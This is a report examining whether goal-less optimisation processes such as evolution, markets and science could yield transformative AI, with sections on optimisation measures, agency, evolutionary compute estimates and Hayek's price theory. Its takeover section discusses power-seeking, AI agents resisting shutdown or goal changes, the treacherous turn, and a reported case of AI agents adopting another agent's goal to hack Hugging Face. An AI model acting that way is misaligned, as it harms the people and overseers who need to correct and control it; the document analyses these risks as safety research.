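# Transformative AI without a goal-directed agent: evolution, markets and science as optimisation processes

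## What optimisation without an agent means

An optimisation process reliably moves a system from many different starting points into a small set of outcomes, despite disturbances along the way. Some of these processes are agents, which represent goals and choose actions by their expected effect on those goals, as a person does when planning a journey. Other processes optimise without having goals or plans as a whole. Natural selection fits animals to their surroundings without foresight, and market prices direct steel and labour to the buyers who will pay most, though nobody plans the allocation. Such optimisation is non-agentic, even when parts of the process, such as the traders in a market, have their own goals.

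Writing about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concerns agents. In the usual story, one AI system ends up with goals that its makers did not intend and takes control from humans to pursue them. Without such an agent, two questions remain. Can processes without goals, such as natural selection, markets and scientific institutions, bring about AI that transforms the world? If they can, does the danger differ from that of one system seizing power? The danger may be the same, because a process without goals can produce agents that have them. Natural selection produced human beings this way, so a process without an agent could in principle produce the kind of AI in the usual story.

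### What counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) used it for AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed definition followed, and an AI technology can meet it in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that then drives such a transition. It could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of all wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of a human. Or it could be an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

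The bar for transformative AI is very high, and people have repeatedly underestimated it. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), Muehlhauser complained that the term reminded readers of the "4th industrial revolution" discussed in business. He responded with a chart of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, in which the change after the industrial revolution was much larger than any around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) applies the same bar to mass surveillance, which was already for sale at the time, and judges that its effects fall far short.

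Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI concerns only its effects. He deliberately left room for systems that lack human-like consciousness and many human abilities, such as ones that speed up a few important sciences and are useless elsewhere. The definition doesn't require an agent, so it leaves the first question open.

### Flint's optimising systems

In computer science, optimisation usually means a program that searches for the best value of some function. Alex Flint wanted a definition that would also cover a team of people building a house. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Flint defined an optimising system as a physical system that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it along the way.

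The first example is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, light, materials and a blueprint for a house. The basin of attraction is every arrangement of living builders and usable materials, and the target is the much smaller set of arrangements that include a house matching the blueprint. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, it will be standing again a day or two later. The system recovers because it contains agents who plan and carry out the repair.

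A tree also recovers from damage. In a sealed cube of soil and air a hundred metres on a side, a single tree will grow towards its full size whether it starts as a seed or half grown. It will still do so after someone strips its leaves or cuts off a branch, and some trees will sprout again from the base after felling. The final shape varies, but the possible final shapes are a tiny fraction of the ways the same atoms could be arranged. Nobody in the cube intends this. Flint adds that one cannot even point to the part that does the optimising, since even DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell and the tree around it.

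Many systems fail the test. Nudging one billiard ball while the others are rolling changes where they all come to rest. A satellite that is nudged stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but a molecule outside has no tendency to go back in, so the system never moves from a larger set of states to a smaller one.

Flint also describes how optimising systems differ in retargetability, or how easily they can be given a different goal, which affects how dangerous they are. A robot that moves a ball to the bottom of a valley stores its goal in a few memory cells, and changing one sign in its code would make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Making a tree grow leaves of another shape would require changing the genes in all its cells at once. If a dangerous process resembles the robot, people at least know what to switch off or rewrite. A process that resembles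 the tree can't be corrected by a small change in one place, and it will also keep working despite a good deal of damage.

The definition is broad enough to include a ball rolling into a valley. Dovetail, a research group that works on the mathematical theory of agents, notes in *Defining optimization* that the field has no accepted formal definition yet. The group is willing to call the ball an optimiser, but considers agents the more interesting optimisers. Flint writes that the vast majority of optimising systems contain no centralised mind. This is surely true, but that majority includes systems as simple as the ball, so we can't infer much from its size about which systems could change the world.

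### Optimisation power in bits

One way to tell the ball from something more formidable is to ask how small a target the process hits. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, and a baseline that gives the probability of each outcome in the absence of optimisation. Let *p* be the share of outcomes, weighted by the baseline, that are at least as good as the one the process achieved. Then

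optimisation power in bits = log₂(1/*p*).

Suppose a factory could arrange its machines in 1,000 ways, all equally likely if someone chose at random, and it ends up with the best one. Then *p* is 1/1,000, and log₂(1,000) is about 10 bits. Landing in the better half of the outcomes is 1 bit, and each further bit halves the size of the target. Hitting a one-in-a-million target is about 20 bits.

Trying 1,000 random factory layouts and keeping the best typically yields about 10 bits of optimisation, with no understanding of factories. Each further bit doubles the number of trials, so 100 bits would take about 10³⁰ trials, which is infeasible. If the design instead has ten parts, each with 1,000 variants, and each part can be scored separately, then testing the parts one at a time takes 10,000 trials and finds a combination that is one in 10³⁰. Organisms and products do not divide so neatly into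 independent parts, but the arithmetic shows why a process that keeps partial successes and builds on them can find designs that guessing never will, even though it requires no more insight.

The measure has two weaknesses, its dependence on a ranking of outcomes and on a baseline, and they matter more for processes than for minds. A mind has preferences that could supply the ranking. For natural selection or a market, the analyst must choose one, such as surviving offspring or profit, and a different ranking will give a different number for the same outcome. The analyst must also choose the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of proposed measures, assumes some default distribution, such as what would happen if nobody acted. If the factory's ordinary practices would have found the best layout one time in eight, the measured optimisation falls from 10 bits to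 3.

Readers of the original post also complained that the formula ignores the number of trials, so it gives the same score to a billion years of mutation and an afternoon of design, and that it does not distinguish intelligence from wealth or power, which also bring about unlikely outcomes. Yudkowsky reserved the word "intelligence" for optimisation that is efficient and works across many domains, rather than equating it with raw bits. The second complaint has force against a theory of intelligence, but this report needs a measure on which a market can score highly without being intelligent. The measure does not capture importance, since putting a shuffled pack of cards in order scores about 226 bits but has no transformative effect.

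### Selection and control

The formula measures how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that this measure obscures a difference between two kinds of space. A selection process can produce any candidate, get a score for it and try another. Demski's example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that tries many candidate solutions to a problem and gradually moves towards better ones. A bad candidate takes a little computing time, and only the final output matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile steering with sensors and fins, gets only one run. Each adjustment changes which paths remain open to the missile, and the paths it did not fly are purely hypothetical.

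The measure in bits is therefore fairly objective for annealing, because the candidates and their scores can be counted. For the missile, it depends on what someone decides an unguided flight would have looked like.

Each kind can also contain the other. A chess program is a controller because it has to play one game well, but it picks each move by searching through many possible moves. A search over many candidates can also produce a controller, as when engineers train a neural network to steer a robot. Demski places bottle caps, thermostats, plants, guided missiles and chess programs on a rough scale, and thinks that things become agent-like somewhere before the chess program.

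Evolution is hard to classify as selection or control. Demski regards it as obviously a selection process. Yet the best criterion in the essay is whether only the end result counts (selection) or every outcome counts as it happens (control), and Demski concedes that evolution is control by this criterion. Evolution has no final output, only organisms that each live once. It also seems like control because its feedback is noisy, since a well-adapted animal can still drown, and because each generation has to start from the last one's genes, which puts most conceivable organisms out of reach. But evolution produces huge numbers of variants in parallel and discards most of them, unlike a guided missile. Demski ends by admitting to some confusion and suggests that the distinction may be more useful for classifying ways of analysing a system than for classifying the systems themselves.

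The objection seems right, but it doesn't apply to a looser sense of selection, in which optimisation means producing many variants and keeping those that score or survive best. Evolution and competition among firms both do this. The objection also brings out a difference in where mistakes happen, which the neat version hides. Mistakes in annealing stay inside a computer, where an engineer can discard them, whereas selection in the world has no model to test variants in first, so its mistakes affect actual organisms, companies and customers.

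Demski also suggests, with little confidence, that a process could steer powerfully towards a bad outcome without any search or planning inside it. On this view, the harm might be severe, but it would not come through a planned "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to defy its overseers.

### No agent anywhere, or no agent in charge

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, roughly defines an artificial agent as something that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. In today's computer science the word means more. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists persistence over time, autonomy, goal-direction and operation in open environments as features of agents, and argues that what is new is their combination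 in one general-purpose system.

A test is more useful than a list for deciding hard cases. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe fails this test because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm passes if it would change its price on learning that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, applies a similar test to a thermostat. If its output were wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it would respond to every drop in temperature with more cooling. Levine concludes that agency comes in degrees, from the thermostat through the chess engine to a human who chooses goals and revises them over decades.

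Kenton and colleagues accept an odd consequence of this test. The thermostat fails, but the thermostat together with its designers passes, because the designers would have built a different device if they had known about the air conditioner. They count the training process of an AI system as an agent for the same reason. By that reasoning natural selection looks like an agent too, because animals' coats will thin if the climate warms for long enough. If so, almost no optimisation is non-agentic. The stricter definition, on which an agent represents goals and acts on expected effects, draws the line where most people would. Coats thin because thick-coated animals have already died or bred less, not because any part of the process forecast that they would.

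Markets and science contain agents, unlike a colony of bacteria evolving resistance to a drug, but no agent is in charge of the whole. A market is full of people and firms with goals, and a scientific field is full of researchers who want both discoveries and jobs. In an ordinary competitive market, nobody plans the price of copper, even though thousands of buyers each have a plan.

An optimisation process made up of people differs in practice from one made up of bacteria, because people can refuse, complain, strike or pass laws. Levine argues that large institutions stay approximately aligned with human interests because, for now, they consist of humans. If so, the safety of a process with no one in charge depends a good deal on who fills its roles, and could change when AI agents replace people, even if the structure stays the same.

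A system without a central agent can also acquire one. Firms form cartels, and governments at war direct whole economies. AI agents can coordinate too. Levine reports that in July 2026 hundreds of them adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the goal came from another AI agent, not from a human.

### The takeover scenario

In a takeover, one AI agent, or a coordinated group of them, deliberately seizes control from humans. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Joe Carlsmith's well-known version in six steps, meant to be complete by 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned agents, which pursue what people intend, prove much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned agents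 seek power over humans; (5) this grows until humanity has no power left; and (6) the loss is an existential catastrophe. The fourth step relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means are useful for almost any end, which Bostrom (2012) developed in *The Superintelligent Will* from earlier work by Stephen Omohundro. For example, an agent that wants to count the grains of sand on a beach and an agent that wants to cure a disease will both do better if they continue to exist, keep their goals unaltered, and have more money and computers. Neither needs to fear death or dislike people to resist being switched off, only to recognise that it could not pursue its goal afterwards.

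Thorstad thinks this thesis is too weak to support the argument. Even if power would help an agent, the agent may not pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering everyone. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other things matter too. The known cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal are also minor. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. As evidence that language models understand people better than that agent understood its task, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. It refused and gave sensible reasons.

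The logical point is good. The evidence from GPT-4o is weak, because a chat model's answer to a hypothetical is a poor guide to what an agent will do with tools and a task, as the Hugging Face agents illustrate. But hacking a website is far less than a bid for total control, and the gap Thorstad describes remains.

Tarsney gives a more exact account of how far instrumental convergence reaches. He considers an agent whose preferences are drawn at random, so that no outcome is favoured in advance, and defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes. He proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful of two positions, under several precise definitions of "wider". He also proves that many pairs of positions cannot be ranked this way. An agent that is easy to please mostly wants protection from the few worst outcomes, while one that is hard to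 please wants a better chance at the few best, and these are different sorts of power. The thesis is most predictive when near-absolute power is within reach, because almost any set of preferences favours having it. It is much less predictive in a world with many powerful actors, where trying to seize control is risky and means giving up other good things.

Markets, research fields and evolving populations operate in a world of many powers. If they are dangerous, an agent's reasoning about the usefulness of power is probably a smaller part of the explanation. Selection can favour some of the same traits without any reasoning, since variants that gather resources and resist removal tend to survive. Levine goes further and suggests that, because agents with inconsistent preferences lose out in trade, competition may over time leave agents that behave as if they were maximising something, whether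 or not anyone designed them to. Tarsney is sceptical of arguments of that kind, but the scepticism is about consistent preferences, and the simpler point about resources and survival does not depend on them.

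## Biological evolution: general intelligence with no designer

Biological evolution is the best evidence that a process without goals can produce something that transforms the world. Life on Earth began with single cells and, without a designer, came to include a species with general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains. Some philosophers and engineers infer that AI researchers can produce general intelligence by searching for it, since even a blind search produced it. The strength of that inference depends on how selection works, how many resources it used, and how much luck was involved.

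### Variation, heredity and selection

Natural selection requires that individuals in a population differ (variation), that offspring tend to resemble their parents (heredity), and that some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves (selection).

In a population of bacteria that share a limited supply of sugar, each cell copies its DNA when it divides, and occasionally makes a copying error, or mutation. Most mutations do nothing or cause harm, but one may happen to let a cell absorb sugar a little faster. The cell's descendants inherit the change, divide a little sooner than their neighbours, and make up a growing share of the population. Later mutations then occur mostly in cells that already have the first one, so improvements build up.

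The replicator equation describes how fast a variant spreads. Let *p* be the share of the population that carries it and *s* its advantage, so that carriers leave 1 + *s* offspring for every one that the others leave. In the next generation carriers number *p*(1 + *s*) and the others 1 − *p*, which add up to 1 + *ps*. The new share of carriers is therefore

*p*′ = *p*(1 + *s*)/(1 + *ps*).

An advantage too small for anyone to notice in a single lifetime can spread a variant through almost an entire species. If a variant with a 1% advantage starts in 0.1% of the population, its share is 0.101% after one generation and still under 0.3% after a hundred. The long-run pace is easier to calculate using odds, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers, because each generation multiplies the odds by 1.01. To go from 0.1% to 99.9% of the population, the odds must rise from 1:999 to 999:1, a factor of 998,001.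 Dividing the logarithm of that factor (13.81) by the logarithm of 1.01 (0.00995) gives about 1,390 generations.

The equation leaves out luck. A new mutation begins in one individual, which may die before it reproduces, however good its genes are. J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a mutation with a small advantage *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading. For an advantage of 1%, that is one in fifty, so the same mutation will usually have to occur dozens of times before it spreads.

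### The link to Bayesian updating

The replicator equation has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Suppose someone gives a hypothesis the probability *p*, then sees evidence that is 1 + *s* times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The revised probability is *p*(1 + *s*)/(1 + *ps*). The variant's share of the population corresponds to the prior probability, its relative fitness to the likelihood, and the population's average fitness, the denominator, to the overall probability of the evidence. A variant's share rising from 0.1% to 99.9% follows the same path as a sceptic's confidence in a hypothesis rising between those values over 1,390 separate pieces of weak evidence.

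So a population can accumulate information about its surroundings much as a careful reasoner would, even if none of its members can reason. But selection only changes the shares of variants already present, just as Bayes' rule only shifts belief among hypotheses already on a list. New variants have to come from mutation, so the possible kinds of mutation limit what selection can produce.

In *What if eye...?*, Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) evolved eyes and behaviour together in simulated creatures. According to Heise's *AI Simulates Evolution*, the early generations developed pinhole eyes, in which a smaller pupil gives a sharper image, but then stopped improving because a very small pupil lets in too little light. Selection still favoured better vision, but progress resumed only when the simulation allowed mutations that changed how strongly the eye's material bends light. Over hundreds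 of generations, selection turned shapeless clumps of this material into smooth lenses, and the pupils could widen again.

Evolution alters all three of its own ingredients, as Watson, Mills and colleagues point out in *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015). The genes that control an embryo's growth, which themselves evolve, determine which traits can change together. Species change the surroundings that select among them. Cells that once reproduced alone became parts of bodies that reproduce as a whole. Watson and colleagues compare this with learning in a neural network, where many small adjustments to the connections between simple parts improve the whole network's behaviour. If the comparison holds, evolution can get better at evolving, and the two-variant equation understates it. Biologists disagree about whether evolution can improve in this way, and Watson and colleagues acknowledge that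 the conventional answer is no, because selection can't prepare a species for conditions it has not yet met.

### Lenski's bacteria

In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put a single strain of *Escherichia coli* into twelve flasks of sugar solution. The experiment is still running. Every day someone moves 1% of the liquid in each flask to a fresh one, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out. That takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings a day, or roughly 2,400 generations a year, and the populations have now passed 75,000 generations. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample, which they can thaw years later and grow again.

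Researchers can measure evolution directly by thawing a frozen sample of the original strain, growing it in the same flask as its descendants, and comparing how fast the two multiply. On this measure the ancestor's fitness is 1, and the descendants averaged about 1.5 after 10,000 generations and about 1.7 after 50,000. Improvement has slowed a great deal, but Lenski and colleagues found in 2013 that a curve with no upper limit fits the data better than one that levels off. All twelve populations followed roughly the same path and ended up in the same small set of outcomes, which makes this optimisation in the full sense.

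One other change has occurred in only one of the twelve populations. The solution also contains citrate, a possible food that *E. coli* normally can't absorb when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, no population could live on it. Then, at around generation 31,500, one population began to, and it grew several times denser than before.

To find out whether this was a single lucky accident, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski thawed earlier samples from the successful population and let them evolve again. Citrate use re-evolved, but rarely, and only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. They concluded that some earlier mutation had, by chance, made the later ones possible. The decisive step was the duplication of a stretch of DNA, which put an existing gene for absorbing citrate under the control of a switch that stays on when oxygen is present.

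Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich disputed how special that history was. In 2016 they reported that selecting directly for citrate use had produced 46 new citrate-using strains in 12 to 100 generations. Blount and Lenski did not accept that this refuted their account. Still, the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to evolve something on purpose, because changing the selection criterion cut the wait from about 31,500 generations to 100 or fewer.

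The experiment doesn't show whether general intelligence is more like faster growth or citrate use. If it is like faster growth, any reasonable search should find it, but if it is like citrate use, evolution on Earth may just have been lucky, like the flask where that ability evolved.

### Foraging without a reward signal

Bacteria have no nervous system, so Lenski's flasks can't show selection producing intelligent behaviour. Researchers at Harvard University's Kempner Institute have tried to show this in software. Engineers usually train an AI system by giving it a score to improve. In the institute's own account of the work, *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, John (2026) explains that the simulated creatures have no score and learn nothing during their lives. They change only by mutation from one generation to the next.

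*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated world on a grid of up to about a million squares, where the largest populations exceed 60,000 creatures. A small neural network with no memory controls each creature. Each creature has to collect water, energy and "biomass", the material that bodies consist of. If it gathers enough, it can produce a child whose network is a slightly altered copy of its own. Creatures that run out of a resource lose health and die, and whatever they were carrying stays where they fell.

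One simulated world has sea on one side and a beach on the other. At first, creatures that can sense only the square they stand on multiply in the water. Some wander onto land, cannot find their way back, and die. Their biomass stays on land, so the sea supports fewer and fewer creatures. In one typical run, nearly all the biomass was on land after 125,000 time steps, and the last creature died at around step 185,000.

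The researchers then gave the creatures a compass. The same decline began, but at around step 150,000 some creatures were walking inland to eat the remains of their ancestors and then returning to the water. Within another 50,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population remained stable until the run ended at two million steps. With a compass, this behaviour evolved in every run on grids of 256 by 256 squares or larger. In the largest world, it evolved in all four runs with a compass and in one of four without. Small populations often died out before it evolved.

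Creatures that could see the squares around them moved less, ate more and had larger populations than blind ones. They also attacked one another less often, but about three in four of their attacks were fatal.

This shows that selection alone can produce useful behaviour that nobody specified, but the experiment still had designers. Researchers chose the resources, the sensors and the list of possible actions, which includes eating and reproducing, and adding the compass made much of the difference between extinction and a stable population. The creatures are also very simple. Bejjani and colleagues call them agents, as is usual in the field, but each is controlled by a network without memory that turns the current sensor readings into a move without weighing up future outcomes. Evolving a virtual creature that can do mathematics is presumably a distant prospect, since Aaron Walsman, who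 led the project, told the institute that nobody yet knows what it would take to evolve a virtual octopus or bird.

### How much computation evolution used

The argument that search can do what evolution did is old. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of the argument. In the first, computers will soon be fast enough to produce human-level intelligence by rerunning evolution or something equivalent. In the second, evolution's success implies only that intelligence can't be extremely hard to find, so human engineers will probably find it by their own methods.

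The first version depends on how much computation evolution used. The best-known estimate is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra's report on when transformative AI might become affordable. Cotra multiplied rough figures for the time since the first nervous systems appeared and the computation animals performed per second. The first nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, which is on the order of 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that for most of that time the typical ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ arithmetic operations per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any moment. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ operations per second, or 10⁴¹ over the whole period.

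Cotra regarded 10⁴¹ operations as a cautious upper estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative model, because evolution was a wasteful search. Ecosystems set the size of its populations, and chance often decided which animals survived. Cotra thought there was about a 90% probability that 10⁴¹ operations would be enough, even with the methods of 2020.

The number could be far too low or far too high. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022) argues that it counts only the computation done by neurons. Neurons respond to their surroundings, so a rerun of evolution would also have to simulate those surroundings, just as a program learning the board game Go has to keep track of the board. The extra computation might be trivial if something like a video game would do, and enormous if the simulation needed a planet with weather.

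Shulman and Bostrom had already considered this, and thought that an environment built for the purpose, full of tests of abstract reasoning, would probably work better than a copy of nature. They estimated that the search would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second for a year, or very roughly 10³⁸ to 10⁵¹ in total. They added that a well-designed search might reduce this by five, ten or twenty-five orders of magnitude, and that they had no good way to tell which. With uncertainty that large, the first version of the argument can't support a forecast.

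The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later assessment, credits Cotra's report with foreseeing the AI boom but says its central forecast of the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them. Even so, the gap between training and evolution is huge, because on Cotra's figures the nervous systems of our ancestors performed 10²⁶ operations every ten seconds.

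Today's language models learn from human text, so the million-billion-fold gap in computation between them and evolution does not show that engineers search that much better. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that its progress is measured by how well it can compress the information in that text. The text was written by people, whose brains are the result of the 10⁴¹ operations and who had thousands of years to work out mathematics, law and cookery. A model trained on it therefore starts with the results of all that work. The simulated creatures on the beach are a fairer comparison because they start from nothing. The longest of those runs produced foraging after about ten hours on a single chip, or at most roughly 10²⁰ operations.

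Growing up may be a closer match for training a model than the history of life is. Cotra estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ in its first 32 years. A model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations has used nearly a hundred times that many, though only a tiny fraction of what evolution used. This comparison is also imperfect, because a baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a model starts with a design from its engineers. The training figure leaves out the decades of failed experiments behind that design.

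Some of the gap exists because neural network training searches better than evolution does. Evolution gets very little information from each life, essentially the number of surviving offspring. The usual training method calculates, for each of a model's adjustable numbers, which direction of change would reduce the error. This is a large advantage, but nobody knows how many of the fifteen orders of magnitude it explains. Nobody needs to rerun evolution anyway, since its results are available to copy. Scientific institutions produced both the better training methods and much of the text that models are trained on.

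### The planets where evolution failed

The second version of the argument assumes only that evolution found intelligence because intelligence is not very hard to find, so it needs no figures for computation. Shulman and Bostrom object that the history of life would look the same to us even if intelligence were almost impossible to find. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced intelligence, anyone wondering how hard it is to find would still live on one of those planets. Similarly, a biologist who could examine only the flasks in which bacteria had evolved to use citrate would find citrate use in every flask, and might well conclude that it evolves easily.

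How damaging this is depends on what people may infer from the fact that they exist, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the problem with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone who wakes up in one of the first ten rooms has to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

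- Under the **self-sampling assumption**, people should reason as if they were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist. After heads everyone is in the first ten rooms, and after tails only 1% are, so the probability of heads is 100/101.
- The **self-indication assumption** adds that people should favour possibilities in which more observers exist. This makes tails a hundred times as likely before anyone looks at a room number, which exactly cancels the other effect, and the answer is one half.

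On the self-sampling assumption, the fact that humans evolved is not by itself evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, because all evolved observers will find that their ancestors succeeded. On the self-indication assumption, the same fact is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because easy evolution means vastly more observers. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. That seems a good reason not to rest the case on this argument.

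The alternative is to look for evidence that observers were not bound to see. Human existence guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, so clever octopuses are evidence of this kind. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses have memory and use tools. Intelligence also evolved separately in elephants and in crows, which bend wire into hooks to get food. If complex learning had required astronomical luck, it would be very surprising to find it in several lineages.

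The repeated evolution of intelligence in these animals doesn't rule out a lucky event in their shared ancestry. Their common ancestor already had neurons, which may have evolved only once. No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, though humans may have prevented this by killing their competitors and occupying the niche.

The timing of evolution provides a second clue. Suppose a burglar has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error. Some of the locks would normally take far longer than an hour, and we hear only about burglars who succeed. In those rare successes, each hard lock takes about the same time on average, whether it would normally take ten hours or a million years, and about that much time is left at the end. The time left over is therefore evidence of how many hard locks there were. If there were many, the last would usually open just before the hour was up.

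Evolution may have had to get through several hard steps, each unlikely to happen while the planet remains habitable. If all *n* steps are completed before the time runs out, the chance that they are completed within the first fraction *f* of it is *f*ⁿ. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have had about 1.1 billion habitable years left when humans appeared, so *f* is roughly 0.8. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing this early is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. With fifty, it is about one in 70,000. This suggests that there were only a few hard steps, and probably at most one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Even a few could make the evolution of general intelligence very unlikely, because each may be arbitrarily improbable.

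Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary argument survives in a weakened form. This seems right for the period between the first nervous systems and clever animals, which is also the most relevant period for AI engineers because they don't have to recreate the origin of cells. Early neurons might still contain some trick that was very hard to evolve, but this doubt has less force now that networks of extremely simple artificial neurons can do so much. The success of language models can't settle how hard intelligence was to evolve, however, because all the text they learned from comes from a planet where intelligence had already evolved.

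### Evolution's products have their own goals

Selection can favour agents because an animal that can learn and plan adapts to a change within its lifetime, sometimes within seconds, whereas a population needs many generations. This speed is a considerable advantage where food moves around and rivals respond.

Those agents have goals other than reproductive fitness. No animal on the savannah could have calculated how many descendants each of its options would lead to, so selection favoured appetites that tended to result in descendants at the time, such as the desire for sweet food, sex, status and the company of one's children. People now satisfy many of these desires in ways that don't help them reproduce, such as drinking sugar-free lemonade and having sex with contraception. They generally understand that evolution selected for reproductive fitness, but this gives them no reason to want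 it.

Changed surroundings explain much of this, but perhaps not all. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulates creatures that inherit a set of rewards, which determine what they find worth doing, and then learn by trial and error to obtain them. The rewards started at random values, and selection produced a sensible reward for eating. Some creatures evolved a slight dislike of moving, which saves energy, but others evolved a strong liking for it, even though this can make them too active to forage efficiently.

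Selection could in principle bring human desires back into line with reproduction by favouring people who want more children, but this would take far longer than the time since the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960. At 25 years per generation, a variant with a 1% advantage would take about 35,000 years to go from 0.1% of the population to 99.9%, and one with a 10% advantage would take about 3,600.

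## Markets: prices, computing hardware and harm nobody intended

Markets resemble natural selection in that firms try many products and methods, and the ones that cost more than customers will pay tend to disappear. Markets work far faster than evolution, partly because people can think about a product before they build it. Prices also let people respond to events they have never heard of. Markets have supplied much of the hardware and money behind modern AI, although governments and universities helped.

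### How prices use scattered knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the real economic problem is how to use knowledge that is scattered in fragments among many people. If one person knew every resource, production method and preference in an economy, working out the best use of the resources would be a problem of pure logic, but nobody does. Much of the scattered knowledge concerns particular places and moments, such as a machine that is idle or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. Statistics can't convey such facts to a central planner, because they lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters.

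Hayek concluded that the people who know the local facts should make the decisions. But a factory manager who knows the factory well still doesn't know what is happening in the rest of the economy. Prices supply a brief summary of that information. In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way, there is less tin for everyone else, so buyers bid up the price. A manufacturer who sees the higher price uses less tin or switches to another material. Demand for that material then rises, and its other users economise in turn. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin without an order from anyone, and hardly any of them know what caused the shortage. News of it reaches them because each trader's part of the market overlaps with other people's.

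Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, call prices "lossy" summaries, meaning that they discard information that nobody can recover from the price. The price of steel normally reflects what the steelmaker paid for coal, but not the damage from burning it, unless a government imposes something like a carbon tax. So a market that is very good at saving tin can still fail to protect the climate.

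### What a planner would have to compute

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), works out what a fast computer would have to do to get round Hayek's argument. It considers linear programming, a method the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed for industrial planning. The planner gives each product a weight, then looks for the quantities that maximise the weighted total within the limits on labour, materials and machines.

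Before the computer can start, the planner has to set the weights by deciding how many towels are worth one more lab coat, and so on for every pair of products. The planner also needs accurate figures for what every factory can make. Factory managers have good reasons to lie about this, and Shalizi knows of no good mathematical remedy.

Then there is the calculation itself. With *n* quantities to choose, *m* constraints and an acceptable error of *ε*, the best guarantee for the methods Shalizi describes is a number of steps proportional to

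(*m* + *n*)¹·⁵ × *n*² × log(1/*ε*).

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of quantities, the time grows roughly as *n*³·⁵, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. Accepting a rougher answer saves little time, because the error affects the time only through a logarithm.

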